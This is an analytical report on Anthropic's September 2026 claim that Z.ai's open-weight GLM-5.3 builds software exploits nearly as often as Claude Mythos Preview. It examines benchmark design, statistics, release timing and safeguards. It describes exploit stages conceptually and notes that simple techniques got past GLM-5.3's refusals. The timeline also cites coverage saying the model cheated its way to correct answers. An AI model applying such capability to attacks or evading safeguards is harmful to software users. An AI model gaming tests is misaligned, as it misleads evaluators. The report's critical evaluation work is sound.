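# Anthropic's claim that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 can hack about as well as Claude Mythos Preview

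## What Anthropic claimed, and about which models

GLM-5.3 is a large language model from the Beijing company Zhipu AI, known as Z.ai outside China. Z.ai announced it on 14 August 2026 and put it online for anyone to download about two weeks later. On 29 September, the American AI company Anthropic published an analysis of how well GLM-5.3 can hack, meaning find flaws in software and build working attacks on them without human help. Anthropic compared it with its own model Claude Mythos Preview, which it had kept from general release in April because of its hacking ability.

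Anthropic's analysis, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), reported that GLM-5.3 builds complete attacks by itself nearly as often as Claude Mythos Preview. It also said that Z.ai had released GLM-5.3 "without meaningful safeguards to limit misuse". Safeguards are measures meant to prevent misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, screening what users ask or limiting who gets access. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

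Anthropic concludes that GLM-5.3 significantly increases the hacking ability available to malicious people. This depends on two claims, that the model hacks well and that it doesn't reliably refuse malicious requests. A model that hacks badly is of little use to an attacker even if it answers freely, and one that hacks well but reliably refuses criminals is roughly what Anthropic itself wants to offer. Fasano and colleagues acknowledge that the same ability can also help people who defend computer systems. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and its own models look better in the comparison. That is no reason to dismiss the results, but it makes tests by outsiders more valuable than usual.

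### Finding a flaw and exploiting it

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use. An exploit is a program or an input that turns the vulnerability into unauthorised access or control. If the latch on an office building's side door doesn't always catch, the latch is a vulnerability, and a way of jolting the door open is an exploit. But the door leads only to a corridor, and a burglar would still have to get past a badge reader and into a locked filing room to steal anything. An end-to-end exploit covers the whole route from the latch to the files.

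Anyone who keeps testing a program will probably find a flaw sooner or later, and a single failure proves it exists. Using that flaw to reach files is harder because several steps have to work in order, against barriers that the designers added on the assumption that the outer defenses would fail someday. A web browser, for example, runs each page's code inside a sandbox, which keeps a flaw in one part from exposing the rest of the machine.

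Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that earlier benchmarks typically required a model to produce only a "proof-of-concept", an input showing that a bug is real and reachable but not whether an attacker could use it to do harm. Z.ai reported a high score for GLM-5.3 on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find and reproduce vulnerabilities in real software. ExploitBench, a newer benchmark, gives the model a known vulnerability and measures how far it gets towards a complete exploit.

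Claude Opus 4.6, an earlier Anthropic model, was much better at finding vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Opus 4.6's work on the Firefox browser produced 112 bug reports, all genuine. But when Anthropic had it turn vulnerabilities it had found in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits, it succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic reran the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times and got part of the way on 29 more. Mythos Preview also found flaws it could not fully exploit. For example, it discovered a serious memory error in a program that keeps a cloud service's customers apart on a shared machine, but failed to produce a working exploit.

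Two models can be equally good at finding vulnerabilities even if one is better at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* gives an example from the spring. Scores were close to the maximum on many of the benchmarks first used to compare Mythos Preview with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing exploits. The difference showed on ExploitBench and similar tests, where scores had more room to rise. Anthropic's claim about GLM-5.3 is about developing exploits, the harder of the two skills.

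### What open weights change

GLM-5.3 is an open-weight model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines this as a model whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. The parameters, or weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. A closed model such as Mythos Preview stays on computers its developer controls, and users can only send it requests.

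Safeguards are much harder to enforce on an open-weight model such as GLM-5.3 than on a closed one. The developer of a closed model can screen requests, block an account, or withdraw the model. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 can run it on their own hardware, where Z.ai can't monitor its use, and Z.ai can't recall the copies. Most of the protection therefore has to be built into the weights, but users can train the model further until it stops refusing.

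In June, security researchers had raised a related worry about GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2. They feared that advanced hacking ability was becoming much cheaper and easier to get, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). GLM-5.2 cost roughly half as much to run as the American models it rivalled.

### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model, on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic did not explicitly train it to hack, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. They reported that, when directed to, Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old, in OpenBSD, an operating system known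 for its security. The user didn't need much expertise. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model in the evening for an attack that would let them run code on a remote computer, and had a complete working exploit the next morning.

Outsiders had to take much of this on trust. Over 99% of the vulnerabilities were still unpatched, so Carlini and colleagues withheld the details. They instead published cryptographic fingerprints of some of the unpublished findings, which will let readers check later that Anthropic had them in April.

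Anthropic expected models like Mythos Preview to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, because developers can use them to fix bugs before new code ships. In the short run, it thought attackers might have the advantage, because a great deal of flawed code is already in use. It therefore gave Mythos Preview first to a limited group of companies and open-source developers, under the name Project Glasswing, so that they could start repairs before similar models became widely available. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update from 22 May, also justified the restriction by saying that nobody, including Anthropic, had yet developed safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model.

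By the time of that update, Anthropic and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities that they rated high or critical in severity. The internet company Cloudflare alone had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. On 2 June, Anthropic extended the project to roughly 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

The figure of 10,000 counts flaws found, not flaws fixed. Fasano and colleagues repeat it in September as evidence that defenders have a head start. Anthropic's separate scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives some idea of the gap between finding and fixing. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 vulnerabilities in that scan as high or critical severity. Human experts had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that about 91% were real, but only 62% were that severe. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws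 to the software's maintainers, who had patched 75.

Few of the flaws had been patched, partly because many of the reports were only weeks old and the industry customarily allows 90 days before a flaw becomes public. But Anthropic also described maintainers who could not keep up, some of whom had asked it to report more slowly. The 90 days for any flaw Anthropic had reported by 22 May ended by about 20 August, roughly a week before anyone could download GLM-5.3.

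### "Mythos-class", and which Mythos

The day after Anthropic's analysis appeared, the technology site Tom's Hardware published *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026). Anthropic had already used the term "Mythos-class" in its May update for models at the level of Mythos Preview. The headline of *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit Tests* (Abdullahi, 2026) is narrower and better, because it specifies the model in the comparison, the kind of test, and that GLM-5.3 came close without matching Mythos Preview.

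Naming the model matters because by September there was more than one Mythos. Mythos Preview dates from April. In June, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, the Trump administration was debating how Anthropic should release two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. By mid-August Mythos 5 was out in restricted form, and Z.ai was using it as the model to beat. Baptista and Chen (2026), reporting for Reuters on the day Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, wrote that Z.ai put its model slightly ahead of Mythos 5 at identifying vulnerabilities and clearly behind it at converting them into working attacks. (Anthropic has since brought out a Mythos 5.2 as well.)

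Anthropic reported that GLM-5.3, a free Chinese model, had nearly caught up with Claude Mythos Preview, which was then almost six months old. By Z.ai's own account, GLM-5.3 had not caught up with Anthropic's best hacking model, at least on exploits, though the headline could easily suggest that it had.

That is still faster than either company had publicly predicted. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected Mythos-level models to become widely available in 6 to 12 months, or between late November 2026 and May 2027. In June, Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Template-driven GLM-5.2 design system wins through stable frontend patterns* that Z.ai's chief executive had promised Elon Musk that GLM would be "Mythos-class" before the first quarter of 2027. If GLM-5.3 is close to Mythos Preview, it arrived about three months after Anthropic's forecast, half the minimum time Anthropic predicted.

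### Z.ai and the order of events

Z.ai makes the GLM series of language models and released GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 within about ten weeks of each other. The company listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. By late June they had risen more than 2,000%, according to KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate*, as GLM-5.2 drew attention for coming closer to the leading American models in coding and in tasks that take many steps.

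GLM-5.3 uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. In *GLM-5.3*, its own description of the model, Z.ai attributes every gain to post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned from a very large body of data. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing body within the US standards institute NIST, assessed GLM-5.2 in early July. It judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at the time of its release and put its hacking ability at about the level of Claude Opus 4.6, which had managed two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts.

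If Anthropic is right about GLM-5.3's ability, Z.ai covered most of the distance from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview in a couple of months, without a new base model. Anthropic also released those two models about two months apart. But CAISI's comparison of GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6 covers hacking ability in general, and GLM-5.2 may have been somewhat better or worse at building exploits.

The main events of 2026 ran in this order:

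- **7 April:** Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and gave it to the partners in Project Glasswing only.
- **16 June:** Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights.
- **14 August:** Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. As Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) describes, the company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.
- **Around 28 August:** Z.ai released the weights. It did so under the MIT licence, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That licence lets anyone use, change and pass on the model, for profit or otherwise.
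- **17 September:** CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3's hacking ability.
- **29 September:** Anthropic published its analysis.
- **Late October:** Irregular, a company that tests what AI models can do in cyberattacks, released results from simulated attacks on whole networks. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, covered them on 30 October.

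## Z.ai's own tests and its delayed release

The first test results for GLM-5.3 came from Z.ai itself, on the day it announced the model.

### How Z.ai made the model

All of GLM-5.3's gains over GLM-5.2 came from post-training, which turns a base model that can only predict text into one that can carry out tasks. Knight (2026), in *The Powerful Chinese AI Model Experts Warned About Is Here*, describes post-training as giving a model examples of solved problems and letting it learn through experimentation. The experimentation is mostly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

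Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 in more simulated workspaces, and more varied ones, than it had used for GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes one that put the model in a machine-learning engineer's working environment, where it had to find out why a training program was slow, speed it up, and prove that the results had not got worse. Z.ai needed more workspaces than its developers could build, so it had AI agents build them. Other agents graded the work, and Z.ai trusted a grader only if it accepted a correct solution and rejected an unfinished one.

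Z.ai calls the resulting hacking ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. But Axios reported that Z.ai specifically trained the model on cybersecurity tasks to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. Z.ai apparently did not plan for how much better the model would get at exploiting them. Anthropic, by contrast, says it never explicitly trained Mythos Preview to hack.

GLM-5.2's weights had been public since June, so even if Z.ai held back GLM-5.3, another lab with enough computing power and skill could in principle have trained GLM-5.2 in the same direction.

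GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, according to Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* model card. The file record on Hugging Face, where Z.ai published the weights, lists exactly 753,329,940,480. Press accounts have given figures from 320 billion to about 700 billion. The 320 billion figure is for GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller model that Z.ai released separately.

The files take up about 755 gigabytes, far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory. But the model uses only about 40 billion of its parameters for each token (a word or part of a word), so it needs less computation than its size suggests. *GLM-5.3: new post-training and cyber benchmarks* (2026), an article from the Italian consultancy noze, mentions a project that runs the equally large GLM-5.2 slowly on a single machine, using about 25 gigabytes of memory and reading the rest from disk as needed.

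### What a CyberGym task involves

CyberGym, from the University of California, Berkeley, has 1,507 tasks drawn from 188 software projects. Each task uses a real vulnerability that OSS-Fuzz, an automated testing service for open-source software, had already found.

In the standard version, the model gets the program's source code from before the developers fixed the flaw, along with a short description of the flaw. It has to find the flaw in the code, work out what input would reach it, and write that input. The benchmark then runs the program on the input with a sanitizer, a tool that detects errors such as a program writing outside its own memory. The model succeeds if its input triggers an error in the flawed version but not in the repaired one.

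The model therefore doesn't have to discover anything new or make use of the crash. In the office building, this would be like telling someone that a side door doesn't latch properly and asking them to find it and show that it opens.

CyberGym has four levels, which differ in how much the model is told, and scores depend heavily on the level. Noze cites results for GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, which solved 3.5% of the tasks with the least information and 17.1% with the most. Z.ai's model card doesn't name the level used, but the company's earlier models appear on the public leaderboard at Level 1, the standard version, so GLM-5.3's score is probably for that level too.

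Z.ai ran GLM-5.3 at its maximum reasoning effort, with one attempt per task and no time limit. The model worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. To prevent cheating, Z.ai removed each project's version history and blocked nearly all internet access. But it could not remove anything the model had learned about these flaws in training. The flaws became public between 2017 and April 2025, and Z.ai has not disclosed how recent GLM-5.3's training data is. The American models may have had the same advantage.

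### Level on finding, behind on exploiting

The table compares the scores Z.ai published for GLM-5.3, its predecessor and two American models. ExploitGym, the third benchmark, measures how many of 869 exploit-building tasks a model completes within a time budget.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
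| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 | 105 | 181 | 216 |
| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 | 130 | 247 | 293 |

GLM-5.3 solved about ten more of CyberGym's 1,507 tasks than Mythos 5 did. In a single run, a difference that small could easily be chance, so it is better to call the three models level.

The software around the model also affects the score. NSFOCUS, a Chinese security company, reported 95.0% on CyberGym's Level 1 for its own system running GLM-5.3, and 93.6% for the same system running GLM-5.2. The gap between the two models was about seven points in Z.ai's figures but less than two in NSFOCUS's. GLM-5.2 in NSFOCUS's system also scored higher than GLM-5.3 did in Z.ai's test, so CyberGym is now a poor way to tell strong models apart.

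On the exploit tests, GLM-5.3 scored far below Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though it more than doubled its predecessor's score on ExploitBench and more than tripled its predecessor's two-hour result on ExploitGym. Extra time also helped the American models more. With six hours instead of two, GLM-5.3 completed another 25 tasks, compared with 66 for Mythos 5 and 77 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The ExploitGym comparison is rougher than the table suggests. Z.ai calculated the hours partly from each model's typical output speed, so they are not measured running times. Noze's follow-up, *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method* (2026), also points out that Z.ai lists only GLM-5.3 and two Chinese rivals as the models it ran on this test. The figures for the American models must come from somewhere else, possibly from runs with different settings.

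It's also unclear which Anthropic model the scores belong to. Baptista and Chen and others attribute them to Mythos 5, while the model card labels the same numbers "Fable 5 (w/ fallback)". Baptista and Chen describe Mythos as a version of Fable 5 without the cybersecurity safeguards, so the two should have much the same underlying ability. But if safeguards interrupted Fable 5 on some tasks, Mythos 5 could be further ahead than the table shows.

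None of this changes the overall pattern. Z.ai had an incentive to present its model well. The model card has no comparison with Mythos Preview, the older model in Anthropic's claim.

### The 2,436 vulnerabilities

Benchmarks use known flaws. Z.ai also wanted to show that its models could find new ones, and it launched a public register of them on the day it announced GLM-5.3. On 18 August, according to noze, the register listed 2,436 findings in 269 open-source projects. They included flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, and one in code that was four decades old.

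Security companies and university laboratories submitted most of these findings. The security company Clouditera submitted 1,364 of them, or 56%. Laboratories at Tsinghua and Nankai universities submitted 325 and 212, and NSFOCUS submitted 205. Noze concludes that the numbers reflect a coordinated disclosure programme rather than a model. That seems right, because skilled people chose what to scan and presumably checked at least some of the results. Axios also credits the findings to Z.ai's "GLM models" in general, so GLM-5.3 may not have found them all.

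*Z.ai Unveils GLM-5.3, a Revolutionary Open-Source Language Model* (2026) describes many of the flaws as medium to high severity, while Axios reports that more than 1,000 are critical or high. Both descriptions are compatible with the register, which lists 1,097 flaws, or 45% of the total, as critical or high.

Outsiders can't check how many of the flaws are real until more of the details are public. By 18 August, Z.ai had disclosed 53 of the 2,436 findings and was keeping the details of the other 2,383 secret. The published figures don't include how many the software's maintainers had confirmed or fixed. Most of the Mythos Preview findings that human experts checked for Anthropic were real, though fewer were as severe as the model had rated them. Older systems did much worse in the CyberGym researchers' search for new flaws, where 759 crashes led to just nine confirmed, previously unknown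 vulnerabilities.

Z.ai presented all this as help for defenders, arguing that developers of open-source software and small security teams should have advanced tools too, instead of depending on a few companies with closed models. Alongside GLM-5.3, it launched OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for vulnerabilities. It also announced an "Open Source Shield" initiative to audit selected open-source projects and give them access to the model for defensive work. Guillermo Rauch, the chief executive of the web-hosting company Vercel, said his engineers had tried using GLM-5.3 to find bugs and that he expected its low cost to make it "a boon for defensive security work".

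### Two weeks' delay

Z.ai planned to have selected security partners test GLM-5.3 in controlled settings before it released the weights. It also planned to limit the most sensitive cybersecurity functions to verified users under a "trusted access" programme. Subscribers to Z.ai's coding service could already use the model, though only on Z.ai's servers, but Knight described it as being in limited release with trusted partners.

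Z.ai said it had added several layers of protection. One system screens risky requests and another monitors what the model does as it works. The company also trained the model to reject malicious tasks while helping with legitimate ones, such as fixing bugs, teaching security or testing a system with its owner's permission.

Only the last of these, the trained refusals, is part of the weights, so a downloaded copy comes without the screening, monitoring or "trusted access" checks. Z.ai acknowledged that it would lose control over how people used the model. That left the refusals as the main protection, and Anthropic later tested how well they worked.

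Even so, Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying the release of a model's weights. He took the delay as a sign that Chinese developers were getting better at managing the risks of open-weight models. He also compared the plan to Project Glasswing, but said Z.ai treated openness as an asset.

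The comparison with Glasswing is limited, because Z.ai's partners had a head start of just two weeks. Ten days before the planned release, Z.ai was still keeping secret nearly 98% of the flaws it had found. Many were probably still unpatched when the weights came out, and anyone could then use the same model to look for them.

Z.ai announced the release on the evening of 28 August, according to the Chinese technology site IT Home. Noze dates it to 25 August, the day the Hugging Face page was created. Z.ai said it had used the extra two weeks for a comprehensive safety evaluation, but IT Home's report includes no results from it. By 2 September, Hugging Face had counted 94,403 downloads of GLM-5.3.

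GLM-5.3 Flash has the standard MIT licence, but GLM-5.3's licence adds one condition. A company with more than $10 billion in annual revenue must pass a Z.ai security review before it can offer the model to others as a service. This covers the largest cloud providers, which could screen their customers' requests anyway. It doesn't cover a person or small group running the model privately, whose misuse would be hardest to notice.

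## Anthropic's tests of exploit building

Z.ai's model card did not include Mythos Preview, so Anthropic's analysis added that comparison. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) gives the figures. Anthropic ran two benchmarks and had its researchers direct the model in longer sessions, all in isolated environments against targets that existed only for the tests. The Claude models ran with their safeguards off, so the comparison measures the models' abilities regardless of what they would agree to do.

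### How ExploitBench works

The larger of the two benchmarks, ExploitBench (Lee and Brumley, 2026), is built from 41 known flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript in web pages. V8 also runs inside Microsoft's Edge and many other programs, and its developers have spent years making it hard to attack. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any one of these flaws, although all of them already have fixes.

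For each flaw, the model gets V8's source code, a short description of the flaw and the change that fixed it, but no example of an input that triggers it. An attacker is in much the same position when developers have published a fix that many users haven't installed yet. The model can run commands, rebuild V8, test attacks and submit its work for marking any number of times.

The benchmark has 16 milestones, grouped into five stages. Lee and Brumley tested four models in May. The table shows the number of flaws, out of 41, on which each model reached each stage, counting its best result in three attempts. GLM-5.1 is an older Z.ai model.

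| Stage reached | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the flawed code | 41 | 41 | 41 | 38 |
| Triggers the flaw | 37 | 27 | 24 | 13 |
| Gains some control inside V8's own sandbox | 35 | 13 | 12 | 3 |
| Gains control outside that sandbox | 21 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Runs code of the attacker's choice | 18 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the office building analogy, the first two stages are finding the side door and showing that it opens. At the third stage, the model can move freely around the corridor. At the fourth, it has got past the badge reader, and at the fifth, it can take anything from the filing room.

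Software grades all the attacks. To prove that an attack can read memory it shouldn't be able to reach, for example, the model has to return a random number that the grader has just hidden there. The number changes each round, and the attack has to work in all three, so a lucky guess isn't enough. Automatic grading leaves little room for generous or harsh marking, which matters because Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, though whoever runs the benchmark still chooses the settings.

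The test settings can affect results considerably. Lee and Brumley allow 300 turns per attempt, where a turn is one round of thinking and one action. They chose turns over hours because a time limit would penalise a model whose provider had slow servers that day. *Stopping Is Not the Limit* (2026), which uses ExploitBench to study how the way a model is run affects its results, notes that a model may also stop early by declaring that it has finished or that further progress is infeasible. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep going and submit work, GPT-5.5 reached the third stage on 22 flaws instead of 13. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in errors. Mythos Preview built complete exploits for 16 flaws instead of 18.

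A "complete" exploit in ExploitBench also covers only part of an attack on Chrome, because the benchmark runs V8 in a small test program. In the full browser, an attacker who had taken over V8 would still need to escape Chrome's outer sandbox. Anthropic made a similar point in March about the Firefox exploits that Claude Opus 4.6 had built. It called them crude because they worked only in a test environment without the browser's sandbox, and described them as one necessary component of an end-to-end exploit.

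### 50 exploits against 56

In Anthropic's September test, GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56 of 410. These are success rates of 12.2% and 13.7%. (Z.ai's own score of 54.4%, which Baptista and Chen reported in August, and CAISI's 61.1% are much higher because they give credit for partial progress.)

Mythos Preview leads by 1.5 percentage points, or six exploits. If the attempts are independent, the standard error of that gap, meaning how much it would typically vary by chance if Anthropic repeated the test, is about 2.3 points. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from GLM-5.3 being about 3 points better to Mythos Preview being about 6 points better. If the two models were equally good, a gap at least this large would appear by chance in about half of all such tests.

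The test doesn't distinguish the two models, but it doesn't show that they are equal either. At the far end of the range, Mythos Preview would succeed about 60% more often than GLM-5.3, a difference that an attacker or a defender would notice. Anthropic would have needed about 8,000 attempts per model to reliably detect a true gap of 1.5 points. "Almost as often" fairly describes the test results, but Mythos Preview could in fact succeed considerably more often than GLM-5.3, or GLM-5.3 could succeed more often by a somewhat smaller margin.

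### 410 attempts at 41 flaws

The calculation above assumes that the attempts are independent, and they almost certainly aren't. ExploitBench has 41 flaws, and 410 is ten times 41, so Anthropic presumably gave each model ten attempts at each flaw. Some flaws are much easier to exploit than others, so if a model's first nine attempts at a flaw all had the same result, the tenth probably will too.

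This makes a total of 50 hard to interpret. GLM-5.3 could have reached that total by beating five flaws every time and failing on the other 36. If instead every attempt at every flaw had the same 12.2% chance of success, ten attempts each would have beaten about 30 of the 41 flaws at least once. An attacker could then beat almost any flaw by paying for enough attempts, whereas in the first case trying again would waste money.

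Lee and Brumley's results from May suggest that Mythos Preview, at least, is somewhere between the two. It exploited 18 flaws at least once in three attempts, and it succeeded in two of the three attempts on the median flaw among those 18. Its successes were concentrated on flaws it could handle. If every attempt had had the same chance of success, it would have exploited most of those 18 flaws only once.

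For judging only which model does better on these 41 flaws, this bunching makes 2.3 points, if anything, slightly too large an error, because results hardly vary on flaws that a model always or never beats. But the flaws matter mainly as evidence about V8 flaws in general, and for that purpose the test is closer to a sample of 41 than to a sample of 410. The error then depends on whether the two models succeed on the same flaws. If they do, differences in difficulty affect both models alike and mostly cancel out. In the worst case, where each model always beats five or six flaws and none of them are the same, the standard error is about 8 points, and the test would be very weak evidence of which model is better at attacking V8. The totals alone don't show how much the models' successes overlap. A count of the flaws that each model beat, and of those that both did, would help more than another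 few hundred attempts.

### Why Mythos Preview did worse than in May

The Mythos Preview figure is also odd, because the model's success rate fell by roughly half between May and September on what appears to be the same set of flaws. In May it succeeded two times in three on the typical flaw, which across 18 flaws works out at somewhere between 24% and 36% of all its attempts. In September it succeeded in 13.7% of attempts, a drop too big to be chance.

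Anthropic probably ran the September attempts under different conditions or used a stricter definition of success. A lower limit on turns, for example, could explain the difference. In May, Mythos Preview's successful attempts typically took between 110 and 200 turns, so stopping it at turn 150 would have prevented many of those successes. Who ran the test is a less likely explanation, since Anthropic had also worked with the benchmark's researchers to measure Mythos Preview the first time.

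Both models presumably faced the same conditions in September, so the comparison may still be fair. But the same conditions can affect models differently, as when the reminders helped GPT-5.5 and hurt Gemini. If the September settings held Mythos Preview back more than GLM-5.3, the two models would look closer together than they would under the original rules. The settings could also have held GLM-5.3 back more. The safest reading is that the models were level under one set of conditions, in which Mythos Preview performed well below its known best.

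GLM-5.3 may also have benefited from being newer. Lee and Brumley put ExploitBench's code and test environments online, along with transcripts of the publicly available models' attempts. They published the benchmark in May, after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview and three months before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It isn't known whether Z.ai used any of this material in training. If it did, GLM-5.3's score on these 41 flaws would overstate how well it exploits others, which is one reason to want a second test on different software.

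### 100 tasks from open-source software

Anthropic's second benchmark, Binary Exploitation, has 100 tasks from open-source projects covered by OSS-Fuzz, the automated testing service that also supplied CyberGym's flaws. To succeed, the model has to control which instructions the program runs next, usually the decisive step in an exploit. GLM-5.3 did this on 4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview on 6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 scored zero.

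GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which only requires causing an error. Most of the drop to 4% presumably comes from the harder goal, though the two benchmarks may differ in other ways. Even the best models in this comparison fail at least 94% of the time on software that is mostly less heavily defended than a browser.

GLM-5.3's four successes and Mythos Preview's six are too close to show which model is better. Assuming one attempt per task, the gap of two percentage points has a standard error of about three. GLM-5.3's true success rate on tasks like these could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%, and Mythos Preview's from about 2% to 13%, so Mythos Preview might be several times better at this or no better.

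Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on both benchmarks. It may be slightly better, but if the two models were equally good, it would still lead on both a quarter of the time. The second benchmark is more useful as a check on the first. If GLM-5.3 had done well on ExploitBench only because Z.ai had trained it on the flaws it tests, it would probably have fallen far behind on unrelated software, and there is no clear sign that it did.

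### Did the models cross a threshold?

According to Vonk, Anthropic takes the two zeros on Binary Exploitation as evidence that the newer models have crossed a threshold. That could mean that they can do something their predecessors could not or, more strongly, that their ability jumped.

GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are almost certainly better at these tasks than GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6, which both scored zero. GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.2 got different results on four tasks, all in GLM-5.3's favour. If the two models were equally good, a result that one-sided would happen one time in eight, like four coin tosses all landing on the same side, so it is only suggestive. Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 differed on six tasks, all in Mythos Preview's favour, for which the chance is one in 32. For both pairs together, it is about one in 500 or less. In July, CAISI had judged GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 to be about equal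 in hacking ability, so it makes sense that both failed.

But a model that fails all 100 tasks may still have some ability. A model with a true success rate of 1% would score zero more than a third of the time, and one with a rate of 3% would occasionally do so. Opus 4.6 had built its two crude Firefox exploits. GPT-5.5 built no complete exploits in the main ExploitBench test, but it built one when Lee and Brumley ran it in Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool.

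A test that counts only complete exploits can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. Suppose an exploit takes five steps and a model succeeds at each step 40% of the time. It will complete all five about 1% of the time, so it may well complete none of the exploits in a test with 100 tasks. If the model improves to 55% per step, it will complete about 5%. Its success rate at each step has risen by less than half, but its score has gone from roughly zero to about what GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview achieved.

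There is some evidence that Mythos Preview continued a gradual improvement across Claude models, at least in the early steps of building an exploit. Anthropic gave six Claude models the fixes for 18 vulnerabilities and asked them to produce an input that would crash the unfixed program, with three trials for each. The number of vulnerabilities for which a model succeeded rose from 2 for Opus 4.5 to 11 for Opus 4.8, and Mythos Preview succeeded on 14.

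The ExploitBench results from May are harder to reconcile with a smooth rise in ability. Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each gained some control inside V8's sandbox on 12 to 16 flaws, but almost never escaped it. Mythos Preview escaped on 21 flaws and built a complete exploit for 18 of those. Escaping the sandbox seems to be the especially hard step for V8, and a model that can do it can usually complete the exploit. The other models didn't fail simply because they ran out of turns, since they often stopped with plenty left.

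GLM-5.3's 50 complete exploits show that it can get past this step too. GLM-5.1 never did in May, and it gained partial control inside the sandbox on only three flaws. "Threshold" is a reasonable word for this change, which is the one that matters to an attacker because an incomplete exploit is of little use. But knowing that a model has crossed the threshold doesn't tell us how far past it the model has gone. GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview could both be well beyond what Opus 4.6 could do and still differ considerably from each other.

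### A day with a browser

Fasano and colleagues claim that GLM-5.3 can build end-to-end exploits autonomously. Neither benchmark fully tests this, because ExploitBench doesn't go beyond V8 and Binary Exploitation ends when the model takes control of the program. The evidence that GLM-5.3 can build end-to-end exploits comes from sessions in which Anthropic's researchers directed it.

Vonk describes a session in which a researcher set GLM-5.3 to work for a day on a popular browser running on a local machine. The researcher personally spent less than an hour on it. The model found several previously unknown flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and combined them into a web page that could read files from the computer of anyone who visited it. Anthropic reported the flaws to the browser's maintainer.

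This is more impressive than any of the benchmark results. GLM-5.3 had no description of the flaws and no fix to work from, but it found them and used them to get a result that a real attacker would want. Nobody had known of the flaws, so the model can't have learned about them in training.

But it happened once, so we know it is possible but know very little about how often it happens. The description omits how many other sessions produced nothing and whether the researcher tried other browsers first. It also includes no comparison with other models. The same researcher might have got as far with GLM-5.2 in two days, or with Mythos Preview in two hours.

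The hour of human attention is also hard to interpret. An expert may use that hour to choose a promising part of the browser, notice when the model has reached a dead end, and judge which of its ideas deserve more time. A novice could spend a week on the same session and contribute less. Anthropic reported in April that engineers without formal security training had got a working exploit overnight, but they were using Mythos Preview. If GLM-5.3 needs more guidance than Mythos Preview does, that would be hardest to see in a session run by an expert.

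Epoch AI, an outside group that doesn't compete with Z.ai, has since got a similar result. In its report *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) write that GLM-5.3 built attacks on six recent releases of Firefox. Loading a malicious page was enough to expose the files on a user's computer. The model started from fixes that Firefox's developer had published but not yet delivered to users, which is easier than finding unknown flaws. Still, success on six releases is better evidence of reliability than one session.

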